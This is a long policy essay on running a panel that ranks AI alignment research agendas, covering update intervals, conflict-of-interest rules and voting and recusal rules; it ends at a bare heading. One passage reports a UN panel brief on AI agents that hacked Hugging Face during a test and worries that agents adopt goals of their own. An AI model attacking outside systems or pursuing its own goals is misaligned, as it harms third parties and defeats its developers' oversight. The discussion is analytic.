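The second edition also dated quickly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems lacked the capabilities to escape everyone's control and leave no clear way to regain it. In September, a United Nations panel that Bengio co-chairs reported that the conditions for loss of control had occurred together in a real incident. The two statements are consistent, because people stopped the AI agents in that incident. But a funder deciding in September how much to spend on monitoring would have wanted more recent information than the February text.

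Even so, a yearly panel can meet before the grants prompted by the previous ranking have produced results. If a funder needs five months to pay the debate team described earlier, and the team then needs nine months to get its first decisive result, that result arrives 14 months after the ranking is published. The next panel would have to score debate again without it. Raters also disagree enough that agendas would probably change rank between editions even if nothing had happened in the field.

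The $2 million may also leave out volunteers' time. If 60 people each give 30 days, and a day of their time is worth $1,500, each edition uses another $2.7 million of unpaid labour. Many of these people would otherwise be doing the research that the panel ranks. In the model, with six months of production, yearly editions beat two-yearly ones only if the full cost of an edition is below about $5.1 million. Paid and unpaid work together would come to $4.7 million, which is uncomfortably close to that limit.

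Frequent editions can also unsettle researchers. A doctorate usually takes three years or more, so a student who picks a top-tier agenda would see at least two new rankings before finishing. A funder can limit the disruption by applying each ranking only to new grants and letting existing ones run to their next decisive result. But students also think about who will hire them afterwards, and their topic may have become less popular by then even if their grant was protected.

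An outside cost estimate could fit into a yearly cycle if it took about ten weeks, as P5's did. But the estimators would then be permanently at work and have less time to check whether their earlier estimates were right.

### A two-year edition with light updates

The decadal survey is updated through a midterm assessment. A 2005 law requires the National Academies to review each of NASA's science divisions every five years. The first four midterm assessments could suggest corrections, but their statements of task barred the committees from altering the survey's priorities. Midterm assessments can also revisit a survey's decision rules.

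The way this kind of midterm accounts for progress is worth copying, although it would not solve alignment's main problem, which is that the priorities themselves go out of date. The Earth science assessment traced how the administration's own priorities had reshaped the survey's programme and how budget cuts had then slowed it. An alignment update could similarly list which top-tier agendas received money, which didn't, and why. Giving grades would be risky because, as the National Academies point out, a reader can take a low grade as a reason either to spend more on a programme or to cut it.

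A light update must therefore be allowed to move an agenda between tiers. It would cover only the agendas with new evidence and leave the rest of the ranking unchanged. Suppose such an update comes out a year after each full edition, costs $500,000 and restores half the value lost since publication. In the model, the two-year design with updates is then worth $7.7 million a year, compared with $8.2 million for a full edition every year and $6.7 million for a two-year edition without updates. If the $2.7 million of volunteer time per full edition is included as a cost, the two-year design with updates is worth more than the yearly one, at $6.3 million a year compared with $5.5 million.

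These totals are based on guesses, but a second argument for a two-year interval doesn't depend on them. The debate team's 14-month result would arrive in time for the next full edition, as would the outcomes of many pilots and first-stage grants, which the panel could compare with the probabilities forecasters had given.

This option gives up breadth in the off years. Midterm committees can't consult the community the way a full survey does, and an alignment update would have the same weakness. If the update reviewed only the agendas already on the list, a new idea might not be considered for two years. A short call for new agendas before each update, perhaps with one page per proposal, would help. The panel would also have to choose which updated agendas should get a new outside cost estimate, since the budget would cover only a few.

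### A standing panel that revises single items

Medicine's living guidelines are a model for continuous revision. A standing group keeps searching for new studies and changes individual recommendations when the evidence warrants it, without waiting to rewrite the whole document. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization used this format for its advice on drugs, adding or revising recommendations as trial results came in.

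This approach would be harder to apply to alignment research. A doctor can follow a new recommendation on one drug without changing how they prescribe others, but research agendas compete for the same money, so a higher score for one takes funds from another. Clinical trials also measure outcomes such as deaths, which a panel can compare across studies, while two alignment papers may define deception differently. Faster updates alone would not show that the exercise was working. A living guideline is worth maintaining if doctors change their treatment and patients do better, and the equivalent test for alignment is whether grants change and the new ones produce more.

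Each revision takes little work. Rescoring one agenda reliably would take perhaps a dozen ratings, instead of the hundreds that a full list needs. But the new raters may be more generous than the old ones. The panel could check this by asking them to score three or four unchanged agendas as well. If the revised agenda's score rises by a point and the unchanged agendas' scores do too, the increase probably comes from the change in raters rather than a change in the agenda.

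A standing panel would probably need paid staff to read new papers and bring cases to the members, because the reading continues even in months when nothing needs revising and is too steady a job for volunteers. Outside review would also be hard to arrange, since few reviewers will agree to be on call all year, and a revision that skips review may reflect the enthusiasm of whichever members attended. Publishing all changes on fixed dates, say twice a year, would let reviewers plan their time. It would also spare students and team leaders the worry that their agenda could drop a tier at any time.

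Having no standing body also has drawbacks. The National Academies used to suspend their standing committees during a decadal survey, which takes two years or more, apparently to avoid giving agencies contradictory advice. The relevant committee didn't return until February 2012, 18 months after the 2010 astronomy survey came out. Within weeks of the survey's publication, the White House science office asked how its top-ranked space telescope fitted with Europe's Euclid mission. The National Academies managed to answer, but they credit lucky circumstances. They now advise keeping the committees running and suggest short letter reports or workshops when an agency needs a quick answer. For alignment research, even a group of five with a small budget could prevent this kind of gap.

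### Reviews triggered by named events

A panel could also wait for an event to prompt a repeat of the exercise. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a 40-member body that Bengio co-chairs, published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, and its next annual report is due in time for a meeting in May 2027. Between annual reports, that panel writes thematic briefs on fast-moving issues. The first dealt with AI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test at OpenAI. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) dates the hack to between May and July. The brief came out on 21 September, about seven weeks after the end of July and eight months before the next annual report is due.

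The panel could respond in seven weeks largely because its members were already in place. It also published its brief before the text was finished. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), the press release, calls the brief an "advance unedited version". The P5 cost group needed more than seven weeks to produce its preliminary findings, so a review this fast would have to rely on old cost estimates.

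The incident doesn't settle which research should gain priority. The press release calls neglect of basic cybersecurity the immediate lesson, which favours research on isolating test systems. But it treats as more serious the concern that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, which favours research on training. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object to both the panel's choice of incident and its framing. They argue that the agents did what their developer had built them to do, that the failure lay in the company's security and oversight, and that legal liability is a better remedy than a technical fix.

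Their claim that the system didn't fail goes too far. Agents that attack another company during a test are presumably not doing what their developer intended, which makes the attack an alignment problem as well as a security problem. Their complaint about selection is stronger, because a panel of alignment researchers that chooses its own emergencies will tend to choose ones that alignment research can explain.

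The commissioner should therefore name the triggers in advance, and they should include good news and routine changes as well as bad news. Possible triggers are a decisive result from a funded agenda, a serious incident that an outside body has confirmed, or the departure of a funder that pays for a third of the work in some area. A trigger only requires the panel to review its ranking, which it may leave unchanged, whereas a decision rule specifies what should change.

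Event-triggered review does very well in the model if advice goes out of date in jumps. Suppose advice stays fully current until an event makes it worthless, and each year has a 50% chance of such an event. If each edition takes six months to produce, a fixed yearly edition is still worth $8.2 million a year on average. A panel that starts work as soon as an event occurs is worth about $12 million a year, even allowing for a 29% chance that another event occurs before publication and forces it to start again. The panel does better because it saves money in years without events and doesn't have to wait for a scheduled start when one occurs.

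But this assumes everybody recognises the event at once. A gradual change, such as a monitor catching slightly fewer deceptive models each month, may never trigger a review. Panel members would also have to make time at short notice, which favours people whose employers can spare them, and students wouldn't know when to expect the next review. Named triggers work better as an addition to a fixed schedule. For example, the panel could publish a full edition every two years and bring its light update forward when a trigger occurs.

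### Measuring what the model assumes

Nobody knows how quickly advice on alignment research goes out of date. The commissioner could find out by asking the same specialists to score the same 20 agendas for the first edition, two weeks later and a year later. The two-week repeat would show how much their scores change for no particular reason. If the correlation with the original scores is 0.8 after two weeks and 0.4 after a year, about half of the information in those scores has been lost, which suggests a half-life of roughly one year. The panel should also redo its worked budgets to see whether the new scores would change funding, because two agendas can swap places at the bottom of the list without affecting what a funder supports.

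The value of current advice is the hardest input to estimate. Funders could write down their planned grants before reading the ranking and again afterwards. The difference would show how much money the advice moved, but not whether the new grants were better. Judging that would take years of results and, ideally, a comparison with grants that the funder dropped after reading the ranking but someone else funded.

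Costs and delays are easier to measure. Panel members can log their hours, including unpaid ones, and the secretariat can record when the request arrived, when scoring closed, when the ranking appeared and when the first grant was paid. Teams could report the months they lost to changing direction. The formula treats losses caused by each new edition as part of its cost, so $3 million of disruption has the same effect as an extra $3 million in fees.

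These are reasons not to write a permanent repeat interval into the first statement of task. The commissioner could fix the dates of the first edition and of an update a year later, but collect the measurements before setting the date of the second full edition. It would need to reserve money for the second edition at the outset, because otherwise a disappointing first ranking could become an excuse never to test that ranking.

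## What counts as a conflict of interest on an alignment panel

Most people who know enough to rank alignment research have a stake in the result. Some work for frontier developers, some hold grants that the ranking could redirect, and others have spent years on one of the agendas. A conflict of interest is a financial or institutional tie that the panel's conclusions could directly affect. The commissioner has to decide which ties disqualify a candidate and which the candidate only has to declare. The National Academies have written rules on this.

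### The National Academies' test

The National Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence* (2021) bars anyone with a financial interest that the committee's work could affect "directly and predictably". The interests of a spouse, domestic partner or dependent child count too. Financial interests include shares, patents and business ownership, but the policy exempts diversified funds and any asset worth less than $15,000.

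A candidate can also have a conflict through a current relationship with an organisation that stands to gain or lose. Employment, paid advice, expert testimony and a seat on the board all count. Income of any amount counts, so a $500 consulting fee can disqualify someone even though $14,000 of shares in the same company would not. Research support counts unless the organisation awarded it on merit and put no restrictions on the research or its publication.

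Past ties don't disqualify anyone, but members must disclose any from the last five years, along with anything they published in that time that takes a position on an issue central to the study. People who work for the study's sponsor may serve only if they bring unique expertise, have no part in the sponsor's decisions about the subject, and would not appear to compromise the committee's independence.

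The National Academies can appoint someone with a conflict of interest if they find nobody else with the expertise who is available and free of conflicts. They must disclose such an "unavoidable" conflict when they form the committee and again in its report.

"Directly and predictably" is the hardest part to apply to alignment research. A ranking that moves $20 million a year between agendas will hardly change a large developer's share price, so the developer's employees could argue that they have no conflict. The effect is more direct when the panel ranks tests that developers may have to pass.

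The National Academies' earlier *Policy on Committee Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest* (2003) allowed, for example, an employee of an aerospace company to join a broad study of proposed space missions, because a general business interest was only a possible bias. But it called for careful checks when the choice was "telescope A versus telescope B". The alignment panel would make both kinds of judgement, since it would rank broad agendas and look at reference packages from particular teams. If the commissioner commits to following the ranking, the financial effects become more predictable and more candidates have a conflict.

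Staff can use this vagueness to clear people with obvious ties. *Ensuring Independence and Objectivity at the National Academies* (Goozner and Maudlin, 2006), a report from the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a health-advocacy group, describes a case in which the chair of a committee on stem cell research guidelines also sat on a scientific board at Genentech, a biotechnology company working in that area. The National Academies' staff did not consider this a conflict because they thought the bioethical questions would not affect companies differently. An alignment commissioner could avoid such arguments by listing the affected organisations in the statement of task, including every frontier developer and every organisation with a package in the ranking.

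### Applying it to alignment researchers

Under that list, an employee of a frontier developer who owns equity has two conflicts, one from the job and one from the shares. The National Academies could appoint this person only under the exception for unavoidable conflicts.

Someone who left a frontier developer two years ago and still holds $400,000 of its shares has one conflict of interest, the shares. If they sell them, they only have to disclose the old job. Selling may be difficult if the company is private, because former employees may have to wait for it to allow a sale. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, points out that a $15,000 floor, below which a holding doesn't count as a conflict, would let a committee member hold just under that amount in any number of affected companies. Five such holdings would be worth almost $75,000. Adding up a candidate's shares in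 all frontier developers before applying the floor would fix this.

An academic who uses a developer's compute or models is harder to classify. The support is a conflict if the developer can block a paper. If the academic won the compute in an open competition and can publish freely, the support isn't a conflict, and the rule on past ties doesn't require disclosing it. POGO considers this exemption a massive loophole, because a researcher who depends on a company's money has a reason to please the company even when the money comes without conditions.

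Revocable model access shows why this criticism matters for alignment. Suppose a laboratory studies the internal workings of a closed model, and the developer renews the laboratory's access every three months. The agreement doesn't restrict publication, so the access could count as unrestricted support. But the laboratory's leader knows that the developer could end two years of work by declining to renew. The National Academies' test covers how an organisation awarded its support and what conditions it set, but not how easily the organisation could withdraw it. Their 2003 policy came closer to covering this case, since it listed substantial non-financial research support among the interests to check when a committee reviews a programme.

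The National Academies can demand disclosure of anything else that might damage public confidence in a committee, which could include model access if someone asks about it. An alignment panel should ask every candidate which of their projects would stop if a developer withdrew its support, and ask to see the terms of that support. POGO recommends rejecting candidates whose confidentiality agreements prevent them from disclosing a relevant tie, and the same rule seems right for access agreements.

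The sponsor rule covers the commissioning foundation's own staff, officers and trustees, but not a nonprofit researcher whose salary comes from a grant by the foundation. The foundation has no financial interest in the ranking, since it plans to give the money away. The researcher may still have a conflict, because their employer could gain or lose grants.

A strict reading of that would also exclude nearly every academic, because universities compete for the same grants. The 2003 policy expressly allowed faculty members to serve on general studies of funding priorities in their own field. A workable rule for alignment would be that candidates have a conflict if their employer has a package in the ranking. This rule would still miss researchers who depend on the foundation and may hesitate to put its favourite agenda in the bottom tier, even if their employer has nothing to do with that agenda.

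The founder of a research agenda may have no financial conflict of interest. The National Academies require candidates to declare publications from the past five years that defend the agenda, so a founding paper older than that could go undeclared. The Academies may appoint someone with opposing views for balance, and they reject a candidate outright only if the person isn't open to changing their mind.

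Under the 2003 policy, people had a conflict of interest if they served on a committee whose central purpose was to evaluate their own work. The 2021 policy has no such clause, but even the old one would not have excluded the founder of an agenda from a panel ranking 40 agendas, because evaluating any single agenda is not the panel's central purpose. Yet the founder's reputation and students' careers may depend on that agenda's rank. The commissioner should therefore treat founding an agenda as a conflict for that agenda, even though no money is involved.

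Hoped-for employment is the other large gap. Under the 2003 policy, a pending job application was a current interest, but the possibility of applying was too speculative to count. The 2021 policy doesn't mention applications. A young academic who wants to join a developer next year has a reason to avoid offending it. A disclosure form can't measure that hope, but it can cover applications and job talks from the past year, which would at least identify the firmer plans.

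### Whether the National Academies enforce their rules

Goozner and Maudlin examined 320 members of 21 National Academies committees. They found that at least 56 members, or 18%, had financial ties from the last five years to a company or industry with a stake in their committee's study. The National Academies had publicly disclosed industry ties in only 46% of cases. The Academies also relied on members to report their own interests, saying they appointed too many people to check independently.

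The rate doesn't apply to all of the National Academies' work, because CSPI did not choose the committees at random. Most dealt with health or environmental regulation, where industry ties are probably more common. The count also includes past ties, which were not conflicts under the National Academies' rules.

The National Academies' executive officer called the findings "wrong and misleading", according to *National Academies Fail to Avoid Conflicts of Interest on Scientific Panels*. A spokesman for the Academies said CSPI's definition would make it nearly impossible to recruit qualified experts (Schmidt 2006, *Research Issues*). Goozner acknowledged that he had no evidence that industry ties had changed any committee's conclusions.

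The recruitment argument looks exaggerated, since CSPI found no such tie for 264 of the 320 members. Its search of public sources may have missed some ties, but the National Academies had evidently found many qualified people who appeared to have no conflict even under the stricter definition.

BioEdge reports that critics later found that nine of the 19 experts on a 2011 panel on pain relief had current or recent ties to makers of narcotic painkillers. In 2017, the National Academies began printing members' conflicts in the reports instead of only online, according to The Scientist's *National Academies Revise Conflict of Interest Policy*. Their spokesman denied that the criticism had prompted them to review their rules.

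In February 2021, a National Academies committee advised Congress not to make drug companies refund the cost of medicine left over in oversized vials. The Project On Government Oversight found that at least seven of the 14 members had current or past ties to drug companies that the report did not mention. Two others had conflicts that the National Academies had disclosed as unavoidable. While serving on the committee, one of the seven was earning $875 an hour as an expert witness for Merck, which sells drugs in such vials.

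That committee finished its work about seven months before the 2021 policy took effect, so the case doesn't show how well the current rules work. But the 2003 policy already listed expert testimony among the interests that deserved particular attention. The problem was probably more with the checking than with the policy's wording, so the same thing could happen under a better policy.

An alignment panel of 20 people is small enough for staff to read the affiliations and acknowledgements in each candidate's recent papers, where authors often thank whoever supplied money or compute. This would take a few days and catch ties that a candidate had forgotten or thought irrelevant.

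POGO also wants to disqualify anyone who has had a relevant tie in the last ten years, unless the National Academies publicly justify an exception. This goes too far for alignment research because it would exclude most people who have left a frontier developer. They are among the few who know how these companies operate and don't depend on them for a salary.

### The EU and UN panels

Two official panels on AI already have rules about industry ties. The EU's scientific panel helps the European Commission enforce the AI Act, including against companies that provide general-purpose models. The UN's panel summarises research for governments and doesn't make recommendations.

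*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the EU panel's rules, and the European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) adds a detailed declaration form. The UN panel follows the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

| Tie or rule | National Academies | EU panel | UN panel |
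|---|---|---|---|
| Current job at an AI company | Barred if the study could directly affect the company, unless unavoidable | Barred | Allowed |
| Past ties to declare | Five years | Five years | No period stated |
| Shares | Conflict from $15,000 if the study could directly affect their value | Declare above €10,000 or 5% of votes in one company | Declare if they may affect impartiality |
| Non-monetary research support | Not specifically mentioned | Declare | Not specifically mentioned |
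| Publication of ties | Conflicts and relevant ties | Full declarations | Not required by the resolution |
| Members from one organisation | No fixed limit | No fixed limit | Two |

The EU rule also excludes people who have a contract with an AI provider. This could cover the academic whose model access depends on an agreement, a case the National Academies' policy might miss. Taken literally, it could also cover anyone who pays for a chatbot subscription. The regulation seems to avoid this by referring to relationships that could affect a member's independence, but the call for applicants omits those words.

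The Commission's declaration form asks about support for the applicant's research institution as well as the applicant. This question would reveal compute given to a whole department, a kind of support that POGO wants the National Academies to cover in their disclosures too. Declaring an interest doesn't automatically disqualify an applicant, so the Commission can still appoint someone who owns shares in a former employer. Whoever commissions an alignment panel could copy most of this form and add questions about access that a company can revoke, job applications, and research agendas the candidate founded.

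The UN panel relies on disclosure and a limit of two members per affiliation. An early draft from the United Nations (2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose their conflicts, but it covered actual, potential and perceived ones. The final resolution requires disclosure and drops those three words, though it still refers to interests that "may affect impartiality". It also bars UN employees from the panel, a stricter sponsor rule than the National Academies'.

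Nationality can also raise questions. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that when the Assembly appointed the panel's members, Ukraine expressed concern about a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia. An alignment exercise commissioned by several governments might face similar objections.

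The difference between the panels makes sense because the EU panel's advice can lead to action against a company, while the UN panel's is meant to inform. An alignment ranking affects funding, so it has more direct consequences than a UN summary. It therefore needs rules closer to the EU's, at least for people who vote on the ranking.

### How many candidates would remain

The EU filled all 60 seats on its panel without current employees of AI providers, even though it reserved at least four-fifths of the seats for nationals of EU and associated European countries. According to the European Commission, most members work in academia, and the rest come from independent research, civil society and organisations linked to the public sector. Yoshua Bengio sits on this panel and co-chairs the UN's, which suggests that the supply of very senior people is limited.

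A decadal committee with four topic panels would need 55 to 80 people, and the EU's experience suggests that those seats could be filled without company employees. But the EU panel covers many subjects outside alignment, and its members may hold grants, shares or favourite research agendas that would matter in a ranking.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* gives a rough idea of the companies' share of the field. Among about 2,300 safety papers, Google DeepMind appears on 107, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Together, they appear on at most 232 papers, or about 10%. Only about 600 of the papers have a verified link to a safety organisation or funder that the analysis tracks, and the companies' share of this smaller group could be as high as 39%.

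These figures are only a guide to who could serve on a panel, because they count papers rather than people. The companies' ties also extend beyond their own staff. Google DeepMind led 42 of its 107 papers and outside organisations led the other 65, so a rule against recent co-authors of company employees would exclude many academics.

Suppose 200 people are qualified to serve. If 39% of them work for frontier developers, barring employees leaves 122. If half of those depend on a developer for compute or model access, barring them too leaves 61. Also barring everyone whose employer has a package in the ranking might leave 20 or 30. All of these numbers except the 39% are guesses, but they suggest that enough qualified people would remain if the exercise excluded company employees, but not if it excluded everyone with a tie.

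The losses would also fall unevenly across the field. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compares five AI companies with six universities and finds that company research increasingly concentrates on alignment and on testing models before release. *What holds AI safety together* maps co-authorship in 200 papers and finds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produce the most papers per institution but tend to be more insular than universities and nonprofits. If an agenda depends on unreleased models, everyone with first-hand knowledge may work at these companies. The commissioner could then justify an exception for an unavoidable conflict, but it should publicly name the outside experts it approached, with their permission, and explain why none could fill the seat.

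## Rules for seats, votes and recusal

Once the commissioner knows which candidates have a conflict of interest, it has to decide whether to keep them off the panel or let them speak, write or vote under certain conditions. The decision matters most for employees of frontier developers, who know things about unreleased models that outsiders don't.

The table compares five arrangements. Confidential evidence means material such as unpublished results on unreleased models.

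| Arrangement | Who writes the ranking | Who votes | Who sees confidential evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude everyone with a conflict | Unconflicted members | Unconflicted members | Unconflicted members, if developers agree to share it |
| Cap conflicted members at a minority | All members, but an unconflicted chair controls the final text | All members | All members, though a company may refuse to show its results to a rival's employee |
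| Hear conflicted experts as witnesses | Unconflicted members | Unconflicted members | Unconflicted members; each witness sees only their own employer's material |
| Recusal agenda by agenda | Members with no interest in an agenda write its entry | Members with no interest in that agenda | The same members, so the group changes with each agenda |
| Balance rival interests | All sides together | All sides | Probably only neutral staff, because members work for competitors |

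### What developer staff know and what they want

The best reason to involve developer staff is that they know what works on models nobody else can test. Anthropic reported that its automated researchers' best method made no clear difference in its production systems, but companies have little reason to publish most of their failures. A panel of outsiders could put an agenda in the top tier without knowing that several developers had already tried it and given up.

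Staff also know what work is already under way. If a developer is three months from finishing a monitoring tool, a three-year grant to build a similar one may be a waste. Where developers use AI to oversee AI, even their own operators may struggle to understand the resulting system, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Outsiders would find it even harder to understand the system well enough to say which research would help.

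The best reason to exclude AI developers' employees is that they can steer grants to work their employers need or would otherwise pay for. Suppose developers plan to spend $6 million on monitoring research, and the ranking brings in another $10 million from a funder. If the developers then cancel their own spending, funding for monitoring research rises by only $4 million, and they can spend the $6 million on something else, such as training a larger model.

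This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. People who work on a company's problems all day tend to think those problems are important. The Singapore document also notes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to adopt them. A panel with many members who work for developers may be slow to point out that a problem needs less new research and more effort from their employers.

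Inside knowledge is also hard to check. An employee who says "we tried that and it failed" can get a research agenda rejected, and the other members may be unable to find out how hard the company tried.

The exercise would benefit from developer staff mainly by hearing from them, and most of the danger comes from letting them score agendas and write the text. This is a good reason to look for rules that let them speak but not score or write. How much this matters depends on whether conflicts of interest change votes.

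### How financial ties affect votes on drugs

Nobody appears to have studied how ties to AI companies affect votes on research priorities. The closest evidence comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose advisory committees of outside experts often vote on whether the agency should approve a drug.

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) collected data on 221 committee meetings from 2001 to 2004 and analysed votes on specific drugs at 76 of them. Voters with a tie to any affected company were about 10% more likely to support the drug than voters without one. Removing everyone with a tie would have made the vote less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight, but would not have changed any outcome.

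Financial ties can sometimes matter more, as a 2005 committee meeting on three painkillers shows. Members who had received consulting fees from the drugs' makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without the conflicted members, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) covers 15,739 votes by 1,379 members over 15 years. Members whose only financial tie was to the drug's sponsor had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour that members with no ties had. For members who sat on an advisory board solely for the sponsor, the odds were 4.97 times as high. If a member with no ties had a 60% chance of voting yes, the chance would be 69% for a member of the first group and 88% for a member of the second.

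Other results are less clear. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Golec, 2019) found a weak link between conflicts and votes for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict. Under a broader definition, conflicted members were less likely to vote for approval. Experts' characteristics, such as their level of expertise, were more strongly linked to their votes.

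*Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) describes an earlier paper by the same two researchers. Committees with conflicts recommended approval 70.0% of the time, compared with 69.1% for committees without them. The rate rose to 80.0% when the conflict favoured the drug, but the FDA approved 90.0% of the drugs in that group, so they may have been better drugs.

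*Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 21 studies of guidelines, committee reports, opinion pieces and review articles. Documents with financial conflicts were 26% more likely to recommend a drug or device (95% confidence interval 9% to 44%). The estimate for clinical guidelines alone was also 26%, but its confidence interval was wide enough to include no effect. In 15 of the studies, documents with and without conflicts may also have differed in other ways, such as which drugs they covered.

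Together, the studies suggest that financial ties have a modest effect on average but a large one on people who work closely with a single company. A developer's full-time employees are closer to that group than to the average.

The finding that conflicts rarely change an outcome probably doesn't transfer to an alignment panel. Drug votes are yes-or-no decisions, often with a wide margin, and 34 of the 76 votes Lurie and colleagues analysed were unanimous. In a ranking, the best agendas may be a fraction of a point apart, so a small bias could change their order. On the other hand, a drug vote can make or lose a company a fortune, while a ranking of research agendas has less effect on a developer's profits.

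### Excluding everyone with a conflict

The National Academies exclude experts with conflicts of interest by default, and US drug regulation came close to doing the same. A 2007 law capped the number of waivers the FDA could grant to committee members with conflicts, and a 2012 law removed the cap, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026).

*Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* reports that after a law, presumably the one from 2007, effectively excluded members with conflicts, the committees' average expertise dropped sharply and votes for approval went up. If conflicts had been the main reason for approving drugs, votes for approval should have gone down. Less expert members may find it harder to challenge a company's presentation, which could explain the increase. But the law applied to the whole agency, so other changes in the same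 years may have contributed.

Finding enough members can also be difficult. Citeline's *Conflict Over Conflicts* describes recruitment as a persistent challenge for the FDA, especially after the stricter rules took effect. But Lurie and colleagues found that seven of 16 committees had kept their conflict rates at or below 20% before those rules, so some fields have plenty of unconflicted experts.

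By the previous section's estimate, alignment research probably has enough experts to fill a panel without developer staff. Such a panel would lack knowledge of unreleased models, which may matter little for theoretical agendas but a great deal for research on monitoring or evaluation. A panel that can't question a company's published claims might also overrate them, as the FDA's committees may have done.

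A developer could get around exclusion by having an employee resign just before the appointments, serve on the panel, and return after publication. The commissioner could ask members not to take a job at a developer for a year after the ranking appears, but this would put off younger candidates. A developer could also influence the panel from outside by sharing only the unpublished results that favour its preferred agendas.

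### A minority under an unconflicted chair

Medical guideline panels often accept some members with conflicts of interest, as long as they are in the minority. *World Allergy Organization (WAO) Diagnosis and Rationale for Action against Cow's Milk Allergy* had such a panel, with rules that draw on recommendations by the Institute of Medicine, now the National Academy of Medicine, and the Guidelines International Network. Most of the panel, including one of its two co-chairs, had no current material interest in a company whose products the guideline could affect. An independent, anonymous committee judged who had a conflict.

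Organisations don't always follow such rules. *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines and the Biomedical Industry* looked at 41 organisations that said most of a panel must be free of conflicts. Of these, 25 had issued a guideline in which most members disclosed ties to biomedical companies.

Members can also evade a cap by not disclosing their conflicts. *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* found conflicts for 135 of the 254 people who wrote 45 Danish guidelines, but only one guideline included a disclosure statement. An alignment panel could prevent much of this by having its own staff check members' ties and by publishing how many have them.

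A minority can decide the result even if everyone follows the rules. Suppose five members of a 15-member panel work for developers. They score agenda A at 5 and agenda B at 3, while the other ten score A at 3 and B at 3.5. A has the higher mean score, 3.67 to 3.33, although ten of the 15 members prefer B.

| Method | Agenda A | Agenda B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 members | 3.67 | 3.33 | A |
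| Median of all 15 members | 3 | 3.5 | B |
| Mean of the ten members without conflicts | 3 | 3.5 | B |

The five developer employees decide the result because they report stronger preferences, whether or not those preferences are sincere. They put A ahead by 2 points, while the other panelists put B ahead by only 0.5. If s is the share of the panel that works for developers, A's average lead is 2s − 0.5(1 − s), which is positive when s is above 20%. Three developer employees would therefore produce a tie, and four would put A first. A one-third cap is far too high in this case, and no cap is safe in every case because the threshold depends on the scores.

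Voters can also gain influence over the mean by exaggerating their scores. If the five lowered their score for B from 3 to 1, B's mean would fall to 2.67, but its median would stay at 3.5. A panel with conflicted voters should therefore use the median.

But the median only protects the panel when the other members mostly agree. Suppose six of the ten still score A at 3 and B at 3.5, but the other four reverse those scores. Without the developers, B has the higher median, 3.5 to 3. With them, A leads by the same margin. Using the median also discards most of what developer staff know if their scores of 5 reflect a successful test on an unreleased model.

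An unconflicted chair can stop developer staff from controlling the wording and the order of discussion, but not from shifting the scores. The commissioner should therefore publish the results with and without the conflicted members' votes. If the two rankings match, readers have less reason to dispute the result. If they differ, the panel has to explain which one it recommends.

### Witnesses without a vote

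A panel can use developers' knowledge without giving them a vote. In *European Association of Endoscopic Surgery Clinical Practice Guideline Protocol*, experts with significant conflicts act as external advisers. They discuss the evidence with the panel but take no part in the vote or the discussion that produces the final recommendations.

Hisatome, Hamada and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Recommendations Made by Committee Members with and without Financial Conflict*, tested how experts barred from voting because of financial conflicts would have voted. Eight of the 26 members of a Japanese panel on gout and high uric acid had such conflicts, so they could join the deliberation but not vote. The researchers asked these eight to cast trial votes on three questions about when doctors should prescribe drugs that lower uric acid.

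The two groups leaned the same way on all three questions, and the conflicted members were sometimes stricter. For patients with heart failure, four of the eight conflicted members rejected the drugs outright, compared with two of the other 18.

This is weak evidence that conflicts are harmless. The eight knew that their votes didn't count and that the researchers would analyse those votes, which gave them a reason to look impartial. They had also taken part in the deliberation, so they may already have influenced the other 18. But the method is worth copying. An alignment panel could ask its developer witnesses to score every agenda, publish their median separately and ask them to explain any large difference from the panel's score. Readers would see where insiders disagree with the panel, and the insiders' scores would not affect the ranking.

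Even a non-voting member can reduce public trust in a panel. FDA committees may have a non-voting industry representative who is exempt from the conflict-of-interest requirements. In April 2025, the FDA's commissioner announced that the agency would remove these representatives wherever the law allowed, to reduce perceived industry influence.

Companies can also bring in sympathetic speakers. Lurie and colleagues counted 47 cases in which a drug's sponsor had flown a member of the public to a meeting to speak. At least 32 speakers represented patient groups that had received money from a company with a stake in the discussion. More recently, GAO looked at 17 FDA meetings on opioids and found that 15 of the 22 invited guest speakers had made statements about their financial interests. The FDA can let a guest speaker with a conflict of interest take part without a formal waiver, and it doesn't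 publish how it makes that decision.

The panel should choose the witnesses itself and ask who pays them. It should also send every developer the same written questions, such as which of the listed agendas the company has tried, on what size of model and with how many staff. That would make it harder for a company to mention only convenient results. Witnesses could check the draft for factual errors about their own systems, as long as the panel records the changes they request.

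Confidential evidence needs a stricter procedure. A developer could show its results to two or three panel members with no conflict of interest, who would tell the rest only how strong the evidence is and which agenda it supports. The panel should then publish each affected score with and without that evidence. If a developer refuses to show anything, the panel should give its claims little weight.

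### Recusal agenda by agenda

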